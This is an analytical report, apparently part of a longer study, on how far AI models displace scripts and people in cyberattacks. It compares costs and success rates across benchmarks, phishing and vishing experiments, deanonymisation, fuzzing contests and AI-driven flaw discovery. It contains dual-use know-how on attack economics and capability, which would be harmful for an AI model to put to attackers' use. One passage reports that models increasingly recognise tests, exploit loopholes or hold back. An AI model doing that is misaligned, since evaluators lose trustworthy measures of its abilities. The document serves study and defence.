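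| Part of the attack chain | Coverage | What the tests tend to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Some: exploring networks and searching public information | Whether a target is worth the effort |
| Weaponization and exploitation | Heavy: most of Epoch AI's collection | Whether the attacker could have used an existing exploit |
| Delivery | Light: mostly technical routes into a system | A real person who has to believe a message |
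| Installation, and command and control | Light | Defenders who look for the intruder over weeks |
| Actions on objectives | Some: spreading through test networks and copying data | What the data is worth and whether anybody pays |

Even tests that cover several stages may stop before the attacker profits. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) ranks models with an index based on seven stages, from scanning the target to gaining control of its network. The index leaves out how a criminal would then make money from that control, although Booz Allen Hamilton describes the seven stages as the full kill chain. The company sells cybersecurity consulting, so it has a commercial interest in the threat it describes.

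This uneven coverage can distort comparisons between stages. AI may appear to have advanced furthest in exploitation partly because researchers have the most tests for it. If no test covers extortion, a model could become much better at it without any benchmark score changing.

### What a score means

Most benchmarks report a pass rate, the share of tasks that the model completes. This estimates p, the chance of success in the cost formula, but does not measure c or D. A model that passes 80 per cent of the time for $2 has the same pass rate as one that does so for $200, although an attacker would have very different incentives to use them.

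Cost per success is closer to what the formula requires. *Open AI GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos on Cyber Hacking* reports that a human expert with professional tools took about 12 hours on one task in a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds, making it about 70 times as fast, and cost $1.73. At the $45 an hour that Mayoral-Vilches assumed for an expert, the 12 hours would cost $540, about 312 times the model's cost.

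This is one successful task, so it shows how large the saving can be but not how large it usually is. An average cost per success would have to include the failed attempts. The expert also had professional tools, so this compares a model with a person using conventional software. It doesn't show how much of the task the software could have done with a few minutes of setup.

Researchers also measure the length of task that a model can complete, using the time a skilled person would need. They give the model tasks of many lengths and fit a curve to its successes and failures. A simple curve of this kind is

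P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the time the task takes a person, P(t) is the model's chance of success, h is the length at which it succeeds half the time, and b controls how quickly it gets worse as tasks get longer. The value of h is the model's "time horizon" at 50 per cent reliability.

A horizon means little without its success rate, because requiring a higher rate can shorten it a great deal. If b is 1 and h is three hours, the model succeeds at least 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of up to 45 minutes.

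A time horizon measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take people, not by how long the model works or how many hours of labour it saves. The result depends on the tools those people use. A job that takes ten hours by hand may take ten minutes with the right script. If the researchers time people without that script, the job will count as ten hours of work for the model, even though conventional automation had already cut it to ten minutes.

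### The latest estimates of task length

In *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) estimated that the best models of mid-2025 succeeded half the time at tasks that took an expert six minutes, and that this task length had been doubling roughly every five months. The study combined five benchmarks, with tasks estimated to take an expert between half a second and 25 hours. In *Extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) acknowledged that the earlier study gave each model only one attempt per task and relied on estimates of human time.

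Lyptus Research, an AI safety company, published a larger study in 2026 with ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half the time at tasks that took people about three hours. This horizon had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. The doubling time is close to Peters's, but the horizon is much longer. Even after a year of growth at Peters's rate, six minutes would have become only about 32. Different tasks and test conditions probably explain much of the gap, so the rate of growth is more reliable than the length in hours.

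Test results also depend on how many tokens a model can use. The Lyptus tests allowed two million per task. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, giving GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens for the tasks it had failed raised its time horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At the estimated rate of progress, models would take about ten months to improve that much. An attacker who uses more tokens may therefore get results that a test with a low limit would miss.

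AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a higher threshold of 80 per cent reliability. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI timed people on more than a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. In November 2025 it calculated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months.

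AISI's tasks were too easy to measure the limits of two newer models. The longest task takes a person 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt. When AISI removed its limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved the sixth every time too, and success rates became so high that AISI could no longer calculate a time horizon.

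Models have improved again since then. In December 2026, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest cyber range AISI had built. The range simulated the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research (Digital Journal, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded by publishing *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

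Attackers can also download capable models and run them without a provider's supervision. AISI found that two leading downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tests as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

### What a fair scripted baseline needs

These studies compare models with people or with earlier models. They give strong evidence that AI can do more of an attacker's skilled work than it could a year ago. Because none of them tested a script, they cannot show that a model does the work better or more cheaply than a script does.

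A fair comparison requires giving the script and the model the same information. DeepMind gave its model the attacker's goal, details of the environment and instructions for using its tools. A scanner cannot read a briefing, so the tester has to turn the useful parts into settings, and the time this takes is part of the work of using the script. If the tester skips this step, the script may fail only because it wasn't set to check the right places.

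**They also need the same budget**, counted in money and hours. AISI lets models use up to 100 million tokens in its cyber ranges. Comparing that with one run of a free tool on its default settings would be unfair, because the same money could pay someone to adjust the tool and run it repeatedly. The script's budget should include a share of the cost of building it, as in the earlier break-even calculation.

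**AI and the conventional tool must be tested on the same target, and the tool must suit the task.** A scanner for known flaws will do badly on a new kind of flaw, so comparing AI with it there would be uninformative. A fair comparison uses the best conventional tool that an attacker could realistically get for the task. For some tasks, such as deciding which stolen emails matter, there may be no such tool. The tester should then say so and use a person as the baseline.

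The model often runs conventional tools during the test, so its score partly reflects what those tools can do. Booz Allen Hamilton argues that the real risk comes from the whole system of model, software and tools. A useful test would run the tools alone, the model alone and the two together.

A script and a model may succeed on different tasks, so comparing their totals is not enough. Suppose that on a test of 100 tasks, a script that costs $0.01 per task solves 60, a model that costs $2 per task solves 70, and both solve the same 55. The totals differ by 10, but the model solves 15 tasks that the script does not.

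| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Total cost | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script alone | 60 | $1 | $0.02 |
| Model alone | 70 | $200 | $2.86 |
| Script first, then the model on the 40 failures | 75 | $81 | $1.08 |

Although the model scores 70 and the script 60, the cheapest way to solve the most tasks is to keep the script and use the model only where the script fails. The model then takes over 15 tasks that the script couldn't do and that probably used to need a person. This depends on easily detecting when the script has failed, which is simple in a test with a hidden flag but may be hard in a real attack.

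### Missing defenders, known answers and tests that have become too easy

Many tests have no defenders. AISI's earlier ranges, for example, were small networks without active defences, and the model started with access to them. A failed attempt in such a test uses only time and tokens, so D is close to zero. Suppose the model that costs $1.73 per attempt succeeded once in ten attempts. With no other cost of failure, each success would cost $17.30. If each failure also cost $100, each success would cost about $917, more than the $540 the expert charges.

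Adding defenders could also change how models compare with scripts. A script that repeats the same steps may be easy to recognise, so a test without defenders may overstate how well it works. But a model that tries many things before it succeeds might also attract attention, so it is unclear which benefits more when there are no defenders. AISI has been adding defences to its tests. fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* reports that a model succeeded on every run against the newest range, whose network was configured to resist attack.

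Defenders can also use AI. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* notes that tests that measure only attack leave out the benefit to defenders. A higher score on these tests therefore doesn't mean that successful attacks will increase by the same amount.

Models may also solve challenges by drawing on published answers. Happe and Cito describe one benchmark on which models could solve challenges if people had published explanations of similar ones. Using unpublished challenges, as DeepMind did, reduces this problem. Published answers are especially misleading in a study of displacement because somebody can turn them into a script, so the model may get credit for work that conventional automation could do just as well.

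Most tests also guarantee that there is a flaw to find. A real system may have no usable flaw, and a model could use up a large budget looking for one. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the newest AISI range had no planted flaw, which makes it more realistic in this respect.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) warns that it has become more common for models to recognise when they are being tested and to exploit loopholes in the test. A score could therefore be too low because the model held back, or too high because it found a shortcut to the flag that would be useless in an attack.

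Tests now become too easy within months, and once every leading model passes a test, that test can no longer show which model is best. RAND found that harder capture-the-flag challenges were very difficult for both beginners and technical users in August 2025, even with eight hours and the best chatbots of the time. People without any cyber expertise can now solve all of those challenges with AI agents.

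Such a test is still useful for studying displacement. If a model almost always succeeds, there is little uncertainty left about p, and researchers can focus on whether a script would have done the same job for less. They could run conventional tools on the old challenges at little expense. The challenges already have known solutions and, in some cases, measurements of how long people took to solve them.

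## Choosing targets and deceiving people

Researchers test AI-written phishing on volunteers or employees because only people can show whether a message is convincing. In several of these experiments, one group receives a fixed template like those that mass-mailing software sends. This provides a comparison with conventional automation, which most capability tests lack.

To deceive someone, an attacker may collect data about them, interpret it, write a message and hold a conversation. Before language models, scripts collected much of the data, while people did nearly all the interpreting, tailored writing and talking.

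### Collecting and interpreting data

Search engines and crawlers already gather public web pages for almost nothing, so AI can save attackers little money on this step. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) used ordinary software to collect pages about 4,010 employees of a German university. The searches cost about $20, while running the language models that read the pages and wrote the emails cost about $100. Extracting and summarising facts about people took 59 per cent of the models' running time, and writing the emails took 22 per cent.

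People also spend more time on research than on writing. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, timed themselves producing tailored emails by hand for four people. Research took about 23 minutes per person and writing took 10. A script that downloads pages saves only part of those 23 minutes, because somebody still has to work out which pages are about the right person and which details matter. The researchers' AI tool did this automatically. Its profiles were accurate and useful in 88 per cent of cases, and in 4 per cent it described the wrong person.

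Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, compared language models with conventional software. They took accounts on the technology forum Hacker News, removed the owners' names and tried to match them to LinkedIn profiles. When 99 per cent of the answers had to be correct, language models found 45.1 per cent of the matches, while an older statistical method found 0.1 per cent. Without the step in which a model reasoned about the most likely candidates, the AI system found only 4.4 per cent, so most of the gain came from the reasoning step rather than from search. The older method was designed for structured data such as film ratings, which put it at a disadvantage with free text, but attackers who wanted to automate this work had the same problem with older tools.

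In another test, an AI agent with web access correctly identified 226 of 338 people and named the wrong person 25 times. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct answer. Lermen and colleagues estimate that a human investigator could need hours. Two hours would cost $90 at the $45 an hour assumed earlier. They point out that the models used the same clues a skilled investigator would notice, so the main change is in cost. The people in this test had publicly linked their own accounts before the researchers removed the links, and were probably easier to identify than someone trying to stay anonymous.

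### The 2024 phishing experiment

Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails and randomly divided them into four groups of about 25.

| Type of email | Share who clicked | Human time per email in the cost estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Generic control | 12% | 15 minutes |
| Written by human experts | 54% | 30 minutes |
| Written by AI | 54% | 1 minute |
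| Written by AI, with human corrections | 56% | About 4 minutes |

AI seemed to have caught up with experts since an earlier experiment with 112 people. In that experiment, reported in *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), 30 to 44 per cent clicked on emails written by GPT-4, against 69 to 79 per cent for emails that people wrote using an expert method. However, the later experiment's groups of 25 are too small to show that the two methods work equally well, and the true click rate for its AI emails could plausibly have been anywhere from about 35 to 71 per cent. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) is the journal version of the later experiment and reports on the same 101 people, so it is not new evidence.

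The cost estimates favour AI because they count 30 minutes of work for each recipient of the expert email, even though everyone in the expert group received the same one. Heiding and colleagues assume that a successful fraud brings in $136 and, in their middle scenario, that 2.35 per cent of clicks lead to one. An expert email then earns about $1.72 after delivery costs. Half an hour of labour at the average US wage costs $17.28, so writing a separate email for each person loses money. Divided among the 25 people who received the same email, the labour costs 69 cents each, which leaves a profit of about $1.03 per recipient, compared with about $1.09 for the AI emails.

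The same problem affects the control group, since a criminal writes a template once and a script sends it to thousands of people. Counting 15 minutes of work for every copy makes ordinary phishing look unprofitable in all the scenarios. AI still has an advantage with large and varied audiences, because one shared email would probably work less well for them. But Heiding and colleagues put the tool's development cost at $16,120, which would take about 10,200 targets to recover at Russian wages and the middle conversion rate.

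### Newer and larger experiments

Czybik and colleagues tested phishing on all 7,741 employees of the university as part of its regular security training. They found public information about only 52 per cent of them, so AI could not tailor emails to the rest. Most of those with public information received an AI-tailored email. A senior researcher wrote individual emails to another 100, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each. Everyone else received a generic email, either an old training template or a message written by AI.

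The published click rates are 10.0 per cent for AI-tailored emails, 24.2 per cent for the researcher's, 3.7 per cent for the generic AI email and 4.1 per cent for the template. Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI tailoring almost triples the click rate. But most of the generic emails went to people without public information, who clicked less often on both generic emails. The roughly 600 people with public information who received a generic email are a fairer comparison. On average, about 6.8 per cent of those who received the AI version clicked, as did 4.9 per cent of those who received the template. Counting only delivered emails, as these rates do, the rate for AI-tailored emails is 10.4 per cent. Tailoring therefore raised the click rate to about 1.5 times that of the generic AI email and 2.1 times that of the template. That is still a large effect, although the two generic groups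 had only about 300 people each.

These results can show which performer makes the most money from a given victim. Switching to a better but more expensive method pays when a successful fraud is worth more than

V = (c₂ − c₁) / ((p₂ − p₁) × q)

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs per email of the cheaper and dearer methods, p₁ and p₂ are their click rates, and q is the share of clicks that lead to a successful fraud. The table uses the 2.35 per cent from Heiding and colleagues for q and $45 an hour for the researcher.

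| Performer | Cost per email | Click rate | Cost per click | Most profitable when a successful fraud is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script sending a template | Almost nothing | 4.9% | Almost nothing | Less than about $23 |
| AI tailoring each email | $0.03 | 10.4% | $0.29 | About $23 to $1,610 |
| Expert tailoring each email | $5.25 | 24.2% | $21.69 | More than about $1,610 |

Each of the three performers still does some of the work. The thresholds depend heavily on wages. An equally good writer paid the average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour would be the best choice above about $190. These thresholds are rough because Heiding and colleagues took the conversion rate from legitimate marketing. They also assumed that each person receives only one email and that failures cost nothing.

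AI would probably do better now. Czybik and colleagues used small models that ran on their own hardware, and a brief trial with ChatGPT produced better profiles. More data did not help the small models. Only 6.3 per cent of the people with the longest profiles clicked, against more than 12 per cent of the others. Czybik and colleagues found that the models tended to paraphrase long profiles and lose the specific details. The university had warned employees that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered all the click rates.

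Other recent studies also suggest that tailoring helps moderately. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), participants gave 1,436 ratings of AI-written emails with four levels of personalisation. They rated the most personalised emails 7.6 points more convincing than the least personalised on a 100-point scale. Across all four levels, they said they would open the link 37 per cent of the time, though people may behave differently with a real inbox. Maroni (2026) measured clicks and found that AI-personalised emails did substantially better than a generic one, even among technically aware people.

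### How closely the controls resemble criminal mass mail

| Study | What the control group received | Resemblance to criminals' mass mail |
|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | Real spam, edited until email programs accepted it | Partial: the editing removed features that would normally get it blocked |
| Czybik and colleagues | A training template modelled on a common scam | Close in wording, but the university let it past the spam filter |
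| *Engineered Persuasion* | Less personalised AI-written emails | None: there was no conventional template |
| *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* | Real criminal emails from an industry database | Close, but participants rated the emails and nobody measured clicks |

No experiment in the table combines real criminal mass mail, normal filtering and a count of clicks. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* has the most realistic control, but its researchers considered it unethical to test the AI-written emails on their intended targets.

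Letting generic emails through the filter probably makes the script look more effective than it would be in practice, because email systems block a lot of real spam before anyone sees it. The tailored emails may have benefited less. When Czybik and colleagues ran their phishing emails through the university's filter, it flagged only one of 3,949.

Mass mail has changed too. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) includes examples that appear to be reworded versions of the same message. An attacker can have a model write a few versions and use a script to send them to everyone. In that case, AI replaces the person who wrote the template, and conventional software still sends the mail. Columbia Engineering, whose researchers worked with Barracuda, quotes the lead author as saying that attackers mainly use AI to improve the quality of their emails, rather than to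 change their strategies.

### Translation, voice imitation and live conversation

Scripts did some kinds of deception badly or not at all. Translation software could translate a message, but a scammer often needed a fluent speaker to make it sound natural. A model can do a translator's work in many languages for a fraction of the wage. Barracuda found that AI-generated emails had fewer grammatical errors and more sophisticated language than human-written ones, and suggested that this helps attackers who are not native speakers.

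Phone fraud had a similar gap. Automatic diallers could play a recording to thousands of people, but answering their questions required a person, who had to be paid for every call. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) tested an AI system that held phone conversations for vishing (phishing by voice). It estimated a cost of $0.39 per call and between $0.50 and $1.16 per successful call, which implies a success rate between about a third and three-quarters, depending on how aware the person was of the risk. At the US minimum wage, $0.39 buys about three minutes of work, so at 2024 prices the AI caller was cheaper than a person for all but the shortest calls, though by a smaller margin than for tailored emails.

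People can't reliably tell synthetic voices from human ones by ear. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), listeners correctly identified callers as AI or human only 37.5 per cent of the time. Guessing would have given 50 per cent, so they relied on misleading cues. They also mistook some human recordings for AI. The experiment doesn't show that synthetic voices are more persuasive than human ones.

A frequently quoted statistic about phone fraud compares channels and does not measure AI's effect. Verizon reports that in simulated attacks, the median click rate was 40 per cent higher for voice and text messages than for email. Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR* gives the medians as 2 per cent and 1.4 per cent, a gap of 0.6 percentage points. Verizon had difficulty finding companies that ran voice and text simulations, and its figures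 for them cover only 35 campaigns. More importantly, the result could have been the same if people had written every message. To measure what AI adds, researchers would have to send human and AI messages through the same channel to similar people.

Long conversations take the most labour. In romance-baiting scams, workers befriend or court strangers online for weeks before somebody persuades the victims to put money into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders, many of them trafficked into forced labour. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 per cent of the staff found victims and built trust with them. They worked from playbooks and often copied and pasted their lines, but software could not follow the playbooks because victims' replies varied.

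AI has so far mostly assisted these workers. All 34 insiders interviewed about AI from late 2024 onwards said their operations used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, polish text and draft replies. Fewer than 35 per cent described tests in which one worker used AI to chat with several victims at once, and none reported that AI ran the whole trust-building stage. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for a model. This fits the assignment rule, since coercion had made people cheaper than a machine that might do their job. Falling model prices could change that, and so could police raids, which make it more expensive to house hundreds of workers in one place.

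Gressel and colleagues also tested whether AI could do the work. For seven days, 22 volunteers exchanged text messages with a human and an AI agent, without knowing that one of them was AI. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. About ten volunteers (46 per cent) did so for the AI and about four (18 per cent) for the human. The volunteers also reported more trust in the AI. The study shows that a 2025 model could keep up a friendship for a week. It is weaker evidence that AI would deceive people better than a real scammer, because the human partners were university staff with six hours of training, and the two partners recommended different apps.

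### When cheaper persuasion leads to more harm

Persuasion may not be the bottleneck in an attack. Verizon found that 31 per cent of breaches began with a software flaw and 13 per cent with stolen credentials, compared with 16 per cent for phishing and 6 per cent for pretexting, in which an attacker builds a false relationship with the victim. An attacker who can buy a working password does not need to persuade anyone. Google DeepMind estimated that reconnaissance and delivery together made up 27.5 per cent of the cost of an average attack, so if both were free, the same budget would pay for only about 1.4 times as many attacks. Muncaster (2026), in *AI Is Making Attacks Cheaper, Faster and More Covert, Says ReliaQuest*, reports that the security company ReliaQuest likewise found that AI made attacks cheaper and more polished without fundamentally changing how intruders work.

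The later stages of the attack have a large effect on V. If stronger login checks cut the share of clicks that lead to a successful fraud from 2.35 to 0.235 per cent, all the thresholds rise tenfold. AI tailoring would then be worth its three cents only for frauds that bring in more than about $230, and a victim who yields $136, as in the estimate by Heiding and colleagues, would again receive a template.

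Cheap tailoring brings in people who were never worth the effort before, so some of the attacks Herley called non-scalable could become scalable. Without AI, the choice in the Czybik experiment would have been between a template and an expert, and hiring the expert would have paid off only for frauds worth more than about $1,160. AI takes over the expert's work for frauds worth between $1,160 and $1,610. Between $23 and $1,160, it replaces no writer, because the targets would otherwise have received a template. Most of the change is therefore additional tailored fraud against people of modest means.

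Verizon's figures would leave out much of this, because they end in November 2025 and cover breaches of organisations, while many of the new targets would be individuals. The objection is stronger for attacks on companies, where deceiving an employee is only the first step and defenders can still stop the intruder.

Romance baiting illustrates both arguments. Each conversation takes weeks, so operators drop people who seem unlikely to pay much. Cheaper conversation would give them a reason to keep talking to more of these people. But the workers have to hand each victim to senior specialists, who take the money, and insiders said this stage was too important to delegate to software. If the specialists are already busy, operators could use AI to befriend many more people without making much more money.

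## Finding and exploiting software flaws

An attacker who can exploit a flaw in the victim's software does not have to deceive anyone. The attacker can scan systems for publicly known flaws or search for unknown ones, then must judge which flaws matter and produce an exploit, the code or data that turns a flaw into access. Before language models, conventional tools had automated some of these four tasks far more than others.

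| Task | What conventional tools do | What they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning for known flaws | Scanners compare systems with a list of published flaws | Anything not on the list, and software in an unusual setting |
| Finding unknown flaws | Fuzzers feed a program altered inputs and watch for crashes; code analysers search the source code for risky patterns | Fuzzers miss flaws that only a carefully structured input can reach; analysers miss flaws that depend on how distant parts of a program interact |
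| Judging which flaws matter | Scripts group similar crashes and apply standard severity scores | Whether an attacker could really use the flaw |
| Producing an exploit | Exploit frameworks supply ready-made attacks on known flaws | Flaws for which nobody has written an attack |

Conventional software had even managed to write exploits in the Cyber Grand Challenge, which DARPA (2016) called the world's first all-machine hacking tournament. But the machines worked on an operating system built for the contest, and skilled people still wrote most exploits for real software.

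### GPT-4 against two conventional tools

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested ten language models on 15 published flaws in open-source software. Each model received a description of each flaw and had five attempts to exploit it. GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 (87 per cent). The other nine models exploited none, nor did ZAP or Metasploit, two open-source tools that the paper describes as vulnerability scanners.

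The tools' score of zero is weak evidence. Fang and colleagues could not run them on several of the flaws, and they acknowledge that the tools cannot exploit a flaw on their own, which GPT-4 had to do. Metasploit is mainly an exploit framework, so it works only if someone has already added an attack for the flaw. A fairer baseline would have been a search for a ready-made exploit, or a person writing one. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) repeats the zero without mentioning these limits, and calls the tools commercial.

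GPT-4's success depended mostly on the descriptions. Without them, it correctly identified five of the 15 flaws but exploited only one. This reduced its lead over the tools from 13 flaws to one, which could easily be luck. GPT-4 could also search the web, so it may have found published help for some of the flaws. The experiment therefore showed that GPT-4 could turn a public description into an exploit, which had been a specialist's job, but not that it was better than a scanner at finding flaws.

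The cost estimate also depends on the descriptions. Each attempt cost $3.52 and 40 per cent of attempts succeeded, so a successful exploit cost $8.80 on average. Fang and colleagues compared this with $25 for a person, assuming half an hour of work at $50 an hour. Without descriptions, 75 attempts at the same price would have cost $264 and exploited one flaw. Even if all five attempts at that flaw had worked, each success would have cost about $53. A person would also have needed much longer than half an hour to find a flaw that nobody had described.

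### Big Sleep and the view from 2024

In an assessment from the same year, DFRLab expected AI to be of little help in finding new flaws, and most of the evidence at the time supported this view. One early exception came from Big Sleep, an AI agent built by Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown flaws. In November 2024, Google announced that Big Sleep had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine, in time for the developers to fix it before release.

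Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a flaw that existing fuzzing had missed, and Google's researchers could not find it again with 150 hours of processor time on a fuzzer. The Big Sleep team still thought that a fuzzer tailored to the target would probably be at least as effective, and one flaw cannot show which method finds more. In August 2025 Google announced 20 more flaws that the agent had found and reproduced by itself, although a human expert checked the reports before Google sent them.

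### Models and fuzzers in the AI Cyber Challenge

A much better comparison came from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems to find and repair flaws in real open-source software without human help. In the final, seven systems ran for about 143 hours, each with up to $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, most modelled on old ones. According to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*, the systems together found 54 and repaired 43.

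In the final, the systems found 86 per cent of the flaws and repaired 68 per cent. At the semifinal a year earlier, DARPA reported 37 and 25 per cent. The organisers changed both the software and the rules between the two rounds, so better AI explains only part of the improvement.

In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same flaws after the contest, without any language model. Most studies of AI hacking lack this kind of scripted baseline.

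| | C programs | Java programs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 40 | 23 | 63 |
| Fuzzer alone could find | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Fuzzer missed, but AI-assisted systems found | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Neither found | 2 | 5 | 7 |

More than half of the contest needed no AI at the discovery stage. The fuzzer, which alters inputs more or less at random, did well on C programs, where flaws often cause a crash. It did badly on Java programs, which tend to require more carefully structured inputs, because random changes rarely satisfy a complicated format or condition. A model can read the source code and work out what input the program requires.

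The test favoured the fuzzer in one respect, because Zhang and colleagues ran it only on the parts of the software through which a planted flaw could be reached. In a real search, nobody would know those parts in advance. The fuzzer used 8,906 processor-hours over three runs, which would cost about $445 at an assumed 5 cents an hour, or $13 for each of the 34 flaws. But a real search would also have to cover many parts of the software that contained no flaws.

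The AI side had the advantage of seven teams. Six of their systems each found 7 to 16 flaws that the fuzzer could not, and the total of 22 combines their findings. Individual systems also missed flaws that the fuzzer could find, often because of mundane problems such as a full disk or a crashed server. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied the basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

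All seven teams kept the fuzzer and ran several copies of it in parallel, and six also had models write starting inputs for it. In five systems, a model tried to trigger the flaw directly and passed its attempts, including failed ones, to the fuzzer as new inputs. So AI directed the conventional tool and also found flaws that the tool had missed. Of these 22 extra flaws, 15 were in tasks where the system knew which lines of code had just changed.

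Much of the money still went to conventional computing. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts total spending at $359,000, of which language models accounted for $82,000, or 23 per cent. Most of the rest paid for the machines that built the software and ran the fuzzers and other tools.

DARPA also gives an average cost of about $152 per successful task and contrasts this with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reports of flaws, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. This comparison makes AI look too cheap, because a bounty normally pays only for a flaw that nobody else has reported, while the $152 figure apparently counts repeated submissions. At $152 each, the total cost of $359,000 would pay for about 2,360 successes, but the systems found only 54 planted flaws and repaired 43. One system alone submitted more than 1,200 inputs that triggered the same flaw. Dividing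 the total cost by the 54 distinct flaws gives about $6,600 each, although that also covers the repairs and the real flaws that the systems discovered.

The contest organisers also tested the systems' judgement with 13 alerts like those a code analyser produces, of which eight described real flaws and five were false alarms. Two systems that relied mainly on a model's judgement assessed all 13 and got 10 and 9 right. Calling every alert real would have got eight right, so in this small sample the models of mid-2025 were hardly better than using no judgement. The contest did not test the last task, because a system scored for an input that triggered a flaw, which is usually well short of a usable attack.

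The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. Zhang and colleagues count 25, compared with 18 in the first official announcement. Cybersecurity Dive reports that finalists found another 83 in important software during a bonus round that ended in March 2026.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it judged better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It withheld the model from the public and gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar.

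The first results were much larger in scale than those of 2024. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software in about a month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox after testing it with Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous model. Several partners said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before.

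A tenfold rise in the rate of finding flaws is useful evidence because the partners' earlier flaws were found by people using conventional tools and, in some cases, weaker models. If a team of the same size now finds ten times as many flaws in the same time, the labour per flaw has fallen by 90 per cent. But the partners have not published their staff hours, and each flaw takes time to check, so the real saving could be smaller.

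Anthropic also used its models on open-source software, where outsiders can follow the results. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the number of reports and repairs in May, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated the count.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
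| Repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Repaired, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Between the two dates, the models added about 640 possible flaws a week. Anthropic and its contractors reported about 150 a week, and maintainers repaired about 23. At that rate, repairing the flaws already reported would take almost four years, even if no more arrived. Maintainers will decide that some are not worth fixing, and repairs take time to appear, but the gap is still very large. The limit is now the number of people who can check and repair flaws, rather than how fast the models find them.

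These totals can't be compared directly with conventional tools, because Anthropic did not publish what a fuzzer or code analyser would have found for the same money. Much of this software had already been through years of conventional testing, however, which provides a rough historical baseline. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, had found over 500 flaws that experts had overlooked for decades in open-source software. Earlier testing had evidently missed these flaws, but new fuzzing of the same code might have caught some of them.

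The models probably also used conventional tools. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts every distinct "crash or vulnerability hypothesis" as a possible flaw, so in some cases a program must have run and crashed. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* describes a related commercial product as reading code the way a researcher would, following data from one part of a program to another, whereas older analysers search for known patterns. This is the developer's own description, but it fits the contest results, in which models helped most where random changes to an input were not enough. For Glasswing, the evidence best supports the conclusion that AI found flaws that conventional tools had missed and took over much of the code reading that experts used to do. It is not known whether AI made any fuzzer redundant.

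### How many of the findings are real

By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the possible flaws, or 17 per cent, and confirmed 94.2 per cent of those as real. This is a high rate for any method of finding flaws, but it may not apply to the rest, because Anthropic sends the flaws that appear serious for review first. The definition of "real" is also broad, since it includes flaws that somebody had already reported or that the maintainer does not intend to fix.

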